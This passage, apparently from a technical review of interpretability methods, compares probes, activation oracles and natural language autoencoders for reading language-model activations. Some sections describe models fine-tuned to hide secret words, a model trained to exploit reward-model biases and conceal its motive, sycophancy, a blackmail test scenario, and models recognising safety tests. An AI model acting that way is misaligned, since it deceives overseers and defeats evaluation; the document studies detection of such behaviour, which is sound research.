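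A random layer can preserve this structure because multiplying by a matrix keeps a sparse combination sparse. If x = Dz, where D holds the directions and most of the entries in z are zero, then Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the same few coefficients stay active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make this structure more pronounced, but they left open which effect explains the language-model results.

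The random and trained models did differ in a way that the description scores did not show. Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The spread over tokens is only a rough sign of abstraction, though, because it was highest in the control with inconsistent word vectors.

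Earlier results were more favourable to SAEs. As Heap and colleagues note, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random single-layer language models. Heap and colleagues' smallest models also showed a clearer gap between trained and random versions. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data, whereas many word meanings are.

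### How strong a probe should be

A random encoder controls for what the architecture preserves, but the score also depends on how much the decoder can learn by itself. Researchers have debated this mainly for probes, which predict a single property from a vector instead of rebuilding the whole input.

A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs could succeed by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure how well probes can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only learn the labels word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

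On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was much better at memorising but barely better at the real task. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | Hidden-layer probe, accuracy | Hidden-layer probe, selectivity |
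|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes reach nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer as on the untrained network. Selectivity is much higher on the second layer, which Hewitt and Liang attribute to word identity being harder to read there, so a probe has to rely more on information about parts of speech.

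Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the strongest probe they can find. Like the distortion of a VAE, a probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe brings this bound closer to the true value. On this view, learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing, and penalising a probe for memorising makes no sense. The control task also depends on the vector, because a probe can look up a word's random label only if the vector identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar doubt. Its probe, a prompted language model, scored 74.48% on a control task and so appeared unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

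Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on their view, a perfect probe would show no difference between a trained encoder and a random one if both keep sentences distinct, because mutual information is the same for all vectors that do so.

To get a more informative result, they measured how much information a vector adds beyond the identity of the word. They compared vectors from BERT, a language model that uses the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word. For English parts of speech, BERT added 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on the sentence, it added 0.55 bits out of 4.48.

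In Turkish, BERT appeared to remove 0.13 bits of information about parts of speech. This is impossible because BERT's vector determines the word, so the probe must have missed some of the information in the vector. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work needs a measure of how easily a probe can extract information, but they do not provide one. Usable information is one candidate, because it fixes the family of decoders in advance.

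Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information a vector contains, whereas Hewitt and Liang want to know how much a particular probe's success depends on its capacity to memorise. In their results for finding which word another word depends on, a simple probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained network, a gap of 9.8 points. With a hidden-layer probe, the scores were 92.5% and 86.5%, and the gap shrank to 6.0 points. The stronger probe probably extracted some information from the untrained network that training had made easier to read in ELMo. To find out what training made accessible, one should therefore compare trained and random encoders using the same limited probe.

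*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But the linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the untrained network, so high selectivity doesn't mean that training the encoder put the property there.

Control labels work best when they preserve a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which leaves that shortcut intact. All 50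 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they detected something besides position.

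## Language models that answer questions about activations

A language model is a more flexible decoder than a probe because it can take an activation in its prompt and answer many different questions about it in words. The target model, which produces the activation, and the reader, which answers the questions, are often copies of the same model.

*Patchscopes* (2024) and *SelfIE* (2024) introduced ways to do this without training the reader. In an example from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the target model processed the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The experimenters saved the activation at the last token and put it in place of x in the reader's prompt, "The official currency of x". The reader then completed the sentence as if x were an ordinary word, and named the dirham of the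 United Arab Emirates.

A reader without extra training has never received such activations in place of a token. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore fine-tunes the reader, which means training an existing language model further on this task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another language model writes the training examples. Each example contains an instruction for the target model, a question about that instruction and the correct answer. The reader learns to answer the question from the target's activations.

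Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied data. They added yes/no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that supplied the activations. If v is the target's activation and h is the reader's own activation at the placeholder, the reader continues from

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The reader therefore receives the direction of v but not its length.

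### Where a right answer can come from

The answering model can get a right answer from the activation, the wording of the question, its own general knowledge, or a combination of these. Its general knowledge is the decoder's prior, and any hints in the question are side information.

Suppose the reader answers "dollar" in the coin example. If it would have given that answer whatever the activation was, the activation contributed nothing. If the activation held the words "New Zealand" and the reader supplied "dollar", the activation carried information, but only about text the experimenter already had. If the target model had computed "dollar" itself and the reader found it in the activation, the answer would reveal something about the target's processing. Li and colleagues call information privileged if examining a model's internals can reveal it but prompting the model cannot.

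The wording of the question can also outweigh the activation. When Li and colleagues added to the coin question that the currency "must be" the shekel, a LatentQA reader answered that it was. When they suggested the forint but said they weren't sure, it gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewordings lowered LatentQA's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average.

### Answering from the text alone

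Li and colleagues tested both kinds of reader on six tasks from earlier work. The reader had to name a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, or a star's constellation. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. For the baseline, the same language model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

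| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Success on these tasks therefore doesn't require privileged information. But the baseline doesn't show that the readers didn't use the activations. The LatentQA reader wasn't given the text, and its question didn't name the country, yet it gave the right currency 79% of the time with Llama. It could hardly have done so without information from the activations. Testing a reader with only the question would show how many of these answers were easy to guess.

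To find out whether the activations contained the text, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct it. Given the activations of every token at one layer, this model reconstructed the text almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text averaged 64% on the six tasks, the same as when it received the original.

Reconstructions from a single activation were much worse, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. One changed "Pizza Hut Park" to "the Emirates Stadium", the kind of plausible substitute a decoder prior supplies. Answering from these reconstructions still gave about 30% accuracy, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes when limited to the same layer and one attempt.

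A reader could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from it, which researchers call text inversion. The experiment doesn't show that the readers worked this way. A low score also doesn't mean that the text is missing from the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged only 8% on the six tasks.

### Facts about made-up people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 made-up people, to test for privileged information. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews, then collected activations while the target processed only "My name is" and the person's name. The reader had to supply each fact.

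The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version invents both the names and the facts, including countries and foods. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six facts.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
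|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Patchscopes seems to keep some of its accuracy on the shuffled version, mostly on sports and board games, but repeated attempts account for much of that score. The test inserts each activation into every layer of the reader in turn and counts a success if any of the 32 outputs is right. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model 32 attempts without any activations, it scored 19% on both sports and board games, while Patchscopes scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games.

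The LatentQA reader's mistakes are more informative. After the target had learned the shuffled facts, the reader gave the shuffled country 3% of the time and the original country 94% of the time. The question didn't include the name, so the activations must have supplied either the name or something about its origin. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader relied on its own knowledge of names. But the target started from the same pretrained model as the reader and may also have associated the name with Pakistan, so the activations could have carried that association.

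The readers got nothing right on the fantasy version, although the target had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted the target directly, its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music. But the target may not retrieve a person's favourite food while it processes only the name, so the activation may not contain that fact. A reader may also be unable to name a food it has never encountered.

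Li and colleagues investigated this with a larger fantasy dataset that had at most ten possible answers per question. A simple probe averaged 25% accuracy on 40 people it hadn't trained on, while guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10%. This suggests that the activations held some information about the facts, but the sample is small and some answers may have been more common than others.

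Li and colleagues also trained readers on part of this fantasy world. On questions about people the readers had not learned about, LatentQA averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. The researchers then gave these readers activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned the facts, and asked about people the readers had learned about. LatentQA scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The activations could not have held the facts, but the readers could recover a name from them and supply the facts from their own training.

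### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they created their own with 100 people. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for one trained on all their data. Accuracy reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, but the additional training data made no clear difference there.

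This is some evidence that the oracles found facts the target had learned. But an untrained reader isn't a good baseline for guessing, because training could teach a reader to give short, common answers such as "pizza" even without useful activations. The low accuracy is also hard to interpret, since the targets themselves answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes/no versions.

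In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 target models, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. If the models count equally, always guessing the same word would give at most 5%, so the oracle must have used the activations. The activations may have contained the word itself or only hints from which the oracle inferred it.

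### A fair test

Suppose an experimenter invents 200 people and randomly assigns each a favourite food from ten common foods, with 20 people per food. The experimenter trains the target model on their biographies and checks that it has learned the foods. The reader has never seen the biographies. It receives the target's activation for "My name is Tavin Orrel" and has to choose this person's favourite food from the ten.

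The chance rate is 10%. A reader given only the question also scores 10%, even if it always chooses pizza. If 50 of the 200 people liked pizza, always choosing pizza would score 25%, so an experimenter should measure the question-only score as well as calculate the chance rate.

Now suppose the reader is right for 80 people, or 40%. If it gets another person's activation, its score should fall to about 10%, and it should name that other person's favourite food about 40% of the time.

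The swap shows that the answer depends on the activation, but it doesn't show whether the activation held the food or only the name. If the reader had learned the biographies too, it could recover the name from the activation and recall the food from its own training. To rule this out, the experimenter repeats the test with a copy of the target that never learned the biographies.

| How the reader finds the food | Right activation | Question only | Swapped activation | Target never learned the foods |
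|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recovers the name and recalls the food | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Finds the food in the activation | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the reader's mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine foods, 40% accuracy corresponds to 0.45 bits of information, out of the 3.32 bits needed to specify one of ten foods. The activation holds at least this much information about the food. With 200 people, the standard error at the chance rate is about 2 percentage points, so a score of 14% would be weak evidence that the reader had extracted any information.

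### Readers trained to reproduce text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared ways of preparing a reader to answer questions about activations from the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. They first trained some readers to describe activations well enough for another model to reconstruct them, and others to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text that preceded an activation. They then trained all the readers on LatentQA's questions.

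Both kinds of preparation gave better results than training on the questions alone. The readers trained to reproduce text were often competitive with the others, and they were simpler and took less compute to train. One would expect this if recovering the text were enough to answer many of the questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the evaluations these questions were adapted from. The scores therefore can't show how much the readers found beyond the text.

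Training a reader to reproduce text can also interfere with answering questions. In one evaluation, the readers trained on two or three million passages output attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question.

Simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One change replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version suggests a motive, so a reader could agree without finding that motive in the activation.

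The readers also confabulated. Given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one reader produced an unrelated explanation about brand names, in which users had chosen "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such errors are harder to recognise when a reader is answering a question, because it can build a plausible answer from the question.

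The wording of the prompt also matters for untrained readers. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), an untrained reader received an activation averaged over a scientific document. When asked about the topic, it answered that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for it to continue, its output contained information about the topic, so an answer of "empty" doesn't show that the activation lacks information.

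### Later evaluations

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested publicly released oracles on safety-related tasks. The answers were often too vague to check, and the oracles confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. Text inversion could explain many of the apparent successes, and the oracle's own abilities as a language model could explain others.

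Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, responded with new training data and a set of evaluations called AObench. To make text inversion less useful, they split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part using activations from the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part. Training on these questions instead of LatentQA's raised the average chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

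Bauer and colleagues also found that some poor results came from the oracle's tendency to answer "no" to everything. On a task of detecting sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. They then measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" in each case. For a randomly chosen pair of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case, this measure was higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. A bias that is the same for every activation can't affect this ranking, so the oracle was distinguishing between activations, though it may have done so by recovering the text.

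A comparison with a model that reads the text gives better evidence of how much the activations contribute. One task asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The target model scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. This suggests that the activations helped, but the oracle had also been trained to answer questions, and a fairer baseline would give the text-only model the same training, which the target lacked.

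*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for another effect of wording. The experimenters ask the reader whether the target model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". Because a reader may favour the last option, they ask in both orders and average the results. This removes the effect of order, but both versions still suggest to the reader that the target might be under evaluation.

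Repeated sampling can help users decide which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five confidence measures on four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. If the user can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better. Neither measure shows whether an answer came from the activation or the decoder, since a strong decoder prior can also produce the same answer repeatedly.

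*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that fail to report information the activation holds. According to a post of the same name about the study, oracles built from a model trained to hide a word rarely recovered that word from the model's activations. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a reader that had learned the same facts as the target could seem to find them in the activations. Here, starting from the same trained model instead made the oracle miss information that was there. Building the oracle from the model as it was before this training, as Karvonen and colleagues did, keeps it from inheriting the tendency to hide the word.

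## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question, so it cannot build a plausible answer from the question alone, as an activation oracle can. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short text about it, called an explanation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method and have used it in safety tests of Anthropic's Claude models. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a very similar design that Slava Chalnev developed independently.

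In this autoencoder the input is an activation h, the latent is a text z, and the reconstructor AR is the decoder. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over activations and over the texts that the verbalizer writes for them:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the text only has to convey its direction. They report the fraction of variance explained,

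FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the text scores 0 at best. This no-latent baseline is built into the score, so a reliably positive FVE means that the text carries information about the activation.

People use NLAs to read the latent text, not to recover the activation vector. The verbalizer that writes this text is a language model that can write fluently about anything, so invented details appear in the latent, whereas in an image autoencoder they appear in the output.

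Reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" for activations from texts about dogs, and "dog" for activations from texts about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap them back. The FVE and the mutual information would be the same as for a truthful verbalizer, although every claim about the animal would be false.

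*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. That takes at least 9.3 bits, and a 150-token explanation could hold hundreds. Naming the token that the activation came from would supply many of the 9.3 bits, though it would not distinguish between activations from two different commas. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

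### Guesses first, then reconstruction

A fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, and its first explanations are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the text up to that point. They ask for the features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words, with the last item covering the end of the text. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

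Claude Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. The finished NLAs still write short paragraphs in the style these summaries set.

In the second stage, the verbalizer writes explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that lead to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time, and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm start. FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

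In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Readable explanations therefore depend on the warm start and the penalty, since the reconstruction loss does not require them.

The warm start also contains a no-latent comparison, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use for an engineering decision. They have to choose how strongly to scale up an activation before inserting it into the verbalizer's prompt. For each candidate scale, they train one verbalizer on the correct summaries and another on summaries assigned to the activations at random. They then compare the final log losses:

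gap = loss with random summaries − loss with correct summaries.

With random summaries, the activation doesn't help predict the summary, so the verbalizer can learn only how such summaries usually read. The gap measures how much the activation helps to predict the right summary, so it estimates how much information verbalizers of this design can use. The team picks the scale with the largest gap. In practice, this scale is close to the 75th percentile of the activations' original lengths.

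The estimate is rough because a large scale also shifts the loss at the start of training. Like the cross-entropy gain for text, the estimate leaves out any information that the earlier words reveal. But the same comparison could show how much of an explanation's wording depends on the activation.

### Rewording explanations and deleting claims

A verbalizer might encode hidden information in odd word choices or in the order of its sentences. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but both of these changes also removed content.

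The information therefore lies mostly in the explanations' meaning rather than their wording, but that meaning can still be false. Translating the explanations would probably not expose the swap of "cat" and "dog", because a multilingual reconstructor treats "chat" much as it treats "cat". A reconstructor that never trained with this verbalizer would be a harder test, since it would use the ordinary meaning of "cat". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores that explanations get from the two kinds of reconstructor.

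Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations against the source texts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract each claim about the text and judge whether it was right. About 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about finer details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that fits the subject but does not appear in the passage.

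They then deleted single claims and measured the reconstruction error again. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The related false claims therefore probably carry some information. The differences were noisy in individual texts, so deletion is a poor way to check any particular claim.

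Repetition is a somewhat better guide. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for recurring themes. However, neighbouring activations hold much of the same information and go through the same verbalizer, so mistakes can recur too.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

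An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" hinted at it. The team later found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. Someone guessing from the English text would have had little chance of naming the right language each time, so the explanations almost certainly contained some information about the model.

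Other tests edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The reconstructor converts both the original and the edited explanation into activations, and the difference between them,

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text),

gives a direction to add to the model's real activation. One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which Opus 4.6 usually completes with "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the new lines were odd.

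Adding something mouse-like to an activation might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second test avoids. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did.

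Both tests show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that has the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model's earlier layers, so it would probably turn "mouse" into something mouse-like regardless of where the sentence came from. A direction derived from an edited explanation of some other activation would be a better control than a random direction.

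Another group ran this control on maths problems that Gemma-3-27B had answered wrongly. They picked 65 problems for which the explanation seemed to contain a mistake or an irrelevant idea, removed that part of the explanation and steered the model with the difference. This corrected 11 answers. Steering with directions taken from other problems corrected 10, so there is no sign that the content of the edit mattered.

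### Suspecting a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, even if its output never mentions the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the explanations referred to a test.

This rule is prone to false alarms. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test for no reason, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The rates on tests therefore have to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

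Part of this gap could come from the text. One explanation that counted as aware mentioned a "GPQA-style question", referring to a well-known set of science problems. The verbalizer could have recovered the question from the activation and recognised its style itself, even if the activation held no sign that the target model had recognised it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the team tried this, but it also changed the text that the verbalizer could recover.

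Changing the activations directly gives better evidence. The team computed the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the rate in each of six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The explanations therefore depend on something in the activations, but steering also changes what the model writes, so the text may still explain part of the effect.

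The rates don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model expressed it.

### Knowledge in the verbalizer's own weights

In an auditing test, an automated investigator had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Its creators had trained it on documents about a made-up study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared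 with under 3% for those without one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA only on general texts, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had already been trained on the documents. Some explanations named the made-up study even when the prompt was generic. The study could have been encoded in the activation, or the verbalizer could have recognised the kind of conversation and filled in the study from its own training. The same ambiguity arose for question-answering readers that had learned the same biographies as their targets.

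Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer does not rely on memory alone. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although they presumably started with the same knowledge. A clearer test would be to run the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the documents. The source of the clue may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know what the altered model has learned, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment.

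Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the vector's contribution from the decoder's in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned models to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. NLAs trained for the original model would not have learned which word each fine-tuned model was hiding, so in that setting the word must have come from the differences.

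### A warm start on false statements

If explanations become more truthful because truth helps reconstruction, training should repair a bad warm start. Another team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary Claude had written. The verbalizer learned to copy it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation carries no information and uses up part of the 150-token limit. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

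The team then asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Despite the instructions, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of each one's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text. The table includes two more variants with different warm starts.

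| What the warm start taught the verbalizer | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of ordinary summaries | 0.67 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Quoting the last 64 tokens | 0.67 | Not reported | Not reported |

Starting from false claims barely lowered the final FVE, and training did almost nothing to make the claims true. Even with the ordinary start, explanations became less truthful as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their larger models. The explanations for Opus 4.6 were also far more accurate than those for Qwen, although their FVE was only 0.61. The two teams used different judges, so the percentages are only roughly comparable,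 but the gap is large.

Reinforcement learning removed the remarks about Carthage but kept the false claims about textiles and exercise books, probably because those claims varied with the activation. Training keeps whatever helps tell activations apart, whether it is true or false.

### A few true words, or false words with a pattern

The Qwen team proposed two possible reasons for the high FVE. One is that a few true words in an explanation are enough to produce it. The last paragraph of an explanation usually quotes the token that the activation came from, and both the truthful and the false version tend to get that token right. For a text that broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", both NLAs quoted the fragment "exer" and invented most of the rest of the explanation.

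For example, if half of the variance in the activations depended on the current token, a fifth on the subject and the rest on details, an explanation that conveyed the token and the subject would reach an FVE of 0.7 even if its details were wrong.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* tested this on Gemma-3-12B, whose explanations have three parts. Deleting the first two hardly affected reconstruction, while deleting the last, about the current token, harmed it a lot. Activations at whole words were also easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks, which occur in all kinds of text and so reveal less about the context. The third row of the table is also consistent with this, since an NLA that started from the last paragraph alone reached 0.67.

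These results show that the last paragraph of the explanation matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the last token. The paragraph also quotes nearby words and predicts what comes next, and training can move other information into it. The results lack a baseline that predicts the average activation for each token. If that baseline had an FVE near 0.67, information in the explanation other than the last token would contribute almost nothing to the score.

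The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. A preliminary single-author post, with a full paper in preparation, gives some support for this. The author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B that reached an FVE of 0.41. A language model judged that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations had no support in the source text.

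The author then rewrote 400 explanations in two ways and measured how well the unchanged reconstructor did on each version. Replacing the specific items with others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with Stripe, lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Replacing the topics and styles while keeping the specific items lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider for the NLAs that Anthropic released, where the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

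A few true quotations could account for much of the drop, because the replaced items included quotations and a correct quotation of the current token may be the most useful item in the text. So the drop doesn't show that the reconstructor relies on false names, even though most of the specifics were false.

The swap also both removes the original name (deletion, in Li and Janson's terms) and supplies a misleading one (spoofing). The Gemma-3-12B experiments suggest that spoofing matters here, because replacing a paragraph with one from another explanation was consistently worse than deleting it. The 0.219 is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much the specifics contribute.

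Both explanations could be true. The last-token results support the first, and the damage from deleting related false claims supports the second. Measuring how much the false names contribute would require changing only the names that the source text contradicts and leaving every correct quotation intact. Comparing deletion with replacement would also help.

### Small differences within one kind of text

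An FVE of 0.7 on a broad mix of texts is weak evidence that the reconstructions capture fine details. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1 and an average reconstruction error of 0.3. If the activations for variants of a single maths problem have a variance of only 0.1 and the same error, the FVE among those variants is 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.

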